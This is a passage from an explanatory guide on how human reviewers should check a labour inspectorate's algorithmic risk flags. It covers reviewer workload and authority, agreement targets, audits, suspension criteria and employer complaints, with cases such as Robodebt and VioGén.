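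If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is best estimated at 70% but could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Planted errors also test only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, so reviewers might catch every swapped payroll and still never look for a second company.

A second person can also review some of the same files. EDPS gives 10% as an example of a share to audit and says the sample should include different outcomes. Here, that would mean 100 files, about 62 with kept flags and 38 with dropped ones. The second reviewer should not see the first one's decision. Disagreement shows that the instructions are unclear or that the cases are difficult. Agreement is less informative, since both reviewers may have overlooked the same thing.

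### Time, authority and targets

Reviewers can follow all six steps only if their employer gives them enough time. A reviewer who must review 40 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 11 minutes for each, which is hardly enough to search for a second company and work out staffing hours. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says there is no ideal amount of time, because it depends on the decision. The EDPS suggests limiting the workload per shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during the review. If too many flags arrive, the inspection authority should raise the threshold rather than shorten the reviews.

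Reviewers also need real authority to drop a flag. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared questions from higher authorities.

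A reviewer may have a similar fear. If an inspector visits the restaurant and finds nothing, the reviewer can blame the system, but if the reviewer drops the flag and a newspaper later finds unregistered cooks there, the reviewer is responsible for the decision. The safest choice for the reviewer is therefore to keep every flag. In the example, the reviewers did well, yet about one in 13 of the flags they dropped was correct. If the authority punished each of those mistakes, reviewers would soon stop dropping flags. It should discipline reviewers for not doing the checks, but not for reaching a reasonable conclusion that turned out to be wrong.

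The inspectorate also should not set a target for how often reviewers agree with the system. If the target is 95%, reviewers can drop only 50 of the 1,000 flags. Even if all 50 are false, precision rises from 30% to just under 32%. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers were judging for themselves.

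A target for how often reviewers disagree with flags would be just as bad as one for how often they agree, because reviewers could meet it by dropping flags without reading them. Targets for volume can also lead staff to skip proper checks. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find overpaid benefits, staff were supposed to check the debt notices. Investigations found that many employees processed them without proper review, partly because managers' targets were based on the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

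Training should include real mistakes the system has made. EDPS reports research in which people who had seen a system fail during training showed less automation bias. The restaurant with two companies would make a good exercise for labour inspectors, particularly alongside the version in which the second company doesn't exist, because trainees who saw only the false alarm might learn to distrust every flag based on payroll. EDPS also recommends testing people regularly without the system's help, which would show whether they can still choose workplaces on their own.

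### Differences between inspectors and sectors

A supervisor who sees every reviewer's decisions can notice patterns that no single reviewer would. Suppose five reviewers each receive 200 of the 1,000 flags at random and drop an average of 76, or 38%. By chance alone, a reviewer's share could easily vary between about 31% and 45%, so a difference between 35% and 42% is weak evidence that two reviewers work differently. But if one reviewer drops 60%, that person probably does review flags differently from the others.

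The reviewer who drops the most flags may be careless, or may be the only one who looks for second companies. To find out, the supervisor has to read the recorded reasons and a sample of the files. The random visits to dropped workplaces won't help much, because 50 visits spread over five reviewers would find, on average, fewer than one violator per reviewer.

If supervisors give restaurant flags to one reviewer and construction flags to another, they learn even less from comparing the two reviewers, since the sectors may differ more than the reviewers do. Assigning flags at random solves this, but some files will then go to reviewers who know the sector less well.

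Differences between sectors in how often reviewers drop flags can reveal faults in the model. Suppose reviewers drop 70% of restaurant flags and only 25% of the others, and mention a second company in most of their recorded reasons. The authority should then fix the link between companies rather than ask reviewers to find the same error hundreds of times. If reviewers mostly write just "not convincing", the supervisor needs to find out whether they know something about restaurants or dislike visiting them.

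The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into use until its developers have fixed it. Taken literally, this would rule out the system in the example, where reviewers drop more than a third of the flags. Frequent register errors are a good reason to stop and repair a planning tool, but overrides based on facts that no register contains are not. The same distinction applies to Green's similar argument.

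### Audits and suspension

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised public bodies to examine the risk of discrimination before using automated risk selection and periodically afterwards. Drouen and colleagues found that all the organisations they interviewed carried out some kind of periodic evaluation, but most had not yet made testing for indirect discrimination an explicit part of it. The researchers interviewed staff at only 11 organisations and had a low response to their survey, so they describe the findings as indicative.

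Many of the organisations also said that how a case was selected had no effect on how staff handled it. The researchers didn't observe the work, so this is the organisations' own view. An audit could test it by comparing how thoroughly inspectors searched flagged and unflagged workplaces.

One organisation told Drouen and colleagues that it didn't want more than 50% of its selections to be right, because a higher figure would probably mean that it was focusing too narrowly on certain groups. The concern is reasonable, but a cap addresses it poorly. A list based on detailed complaints from workers might be right 70% of the time without being unfair to anyone, and a system that is right only 20% of the time could still be unfair. Comparing precision between groups, together with random inspections, tests for the problem more directly.

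An outside auditor needs records from both the developers and the reviewers. Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, a set of Norwegian audit questions, includes the question of whether an agency has adequately documented the development, implementation and use of a system. For the restaurant, the records should show the model version, the figures it used, the reviewer's first judgement, the final choice and the reason for it.

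The authority should also decide in advance when to suspend the model, since managers who have paid for a system and built their annual plan on it will be reluctant to stop. These conditions are only reasoned, and each authority would have to set its own limits:

| Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|
| A data feed fails, for example by recording missing payrolls as zero | Suspend at once all flags that use the feed |
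| Visits based on the model find no more violations than comparison visits, two quarters in a row | Return to the previous method while analysts look for the cause |
| Reviewers drop most flags in one sector for the same reason | Suspend flags in that sector and correct the data |
| Precision is much lower for one group of employers, such as migrant-run firms | Suspend the affected flags until analysts can explain the difference |
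| Developers change the model | Test it on a small batch and update the reviewers' training first |

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that operators be able to halt an entire system if they suspect a systemic fault, without risking reprisal. A reviewer who sees 20 restaurants with a payroll of zero in one morning should be able to halt the system without waiting for a committee, and explain afterwards.

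The second condition takes longer to judge. Inspectors make 620 visits a year, or about 155 a quarter. If the true hit rate is 44%, the quarterly figure will usually fall between 36% and 52%, so 38% in one quarter isn't a reason to stop. A fall to 30% would be much harder to explain by chance.

During a suspension, the authority has to keep inspecting, so it should have an older rule or a random list of workplaces ready. It also has to recheck any flagged workplaces that inspectors haven't visited yet. If the fault was in the payroll data, visits planned for other reasons can go ahead.

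### Complaints from employers

An employer may be the first to notice an error that reviewers keep missing. If inspectors have visited the restaurant with two companies three times in three years and found nothing wrong, a complaint from the owner could reveal that nobody has linked the companies. The EDPS recommends accessible ways to appeal and says organisations should use the feedback they receive to improve the system.

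Someone who didn't take part in the original review should handle an employer's complaint. That person can correct the records, check whether the same error affects other employers and record the cause. The complaint itself shouldn't lower the risk score, because employers with something to hide would then learn to complain to lower their scores.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how well the system works. A restaurant chain with a lawyer is more likely to complain than a family that struggles with the language, and an employer may never know about a flag that a reviewer dropped. Complaints reveal false alarms, but employers are unlikely to complain that inspectors failed to visit them, so the authority needs to hear about missed cases from workers and their unions.

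When the authority answers an employer's complaint, it must also not reveal whether a worker's complaint led to the visit. If it tells some employers that a risk score prompted their visit and gives others no reason, the others may guess that a worker complained. It can avoid this by giving the same information to any inspected employer who asks, whatever led to the visit. This could include the register data it holds on the business and how to correct them.
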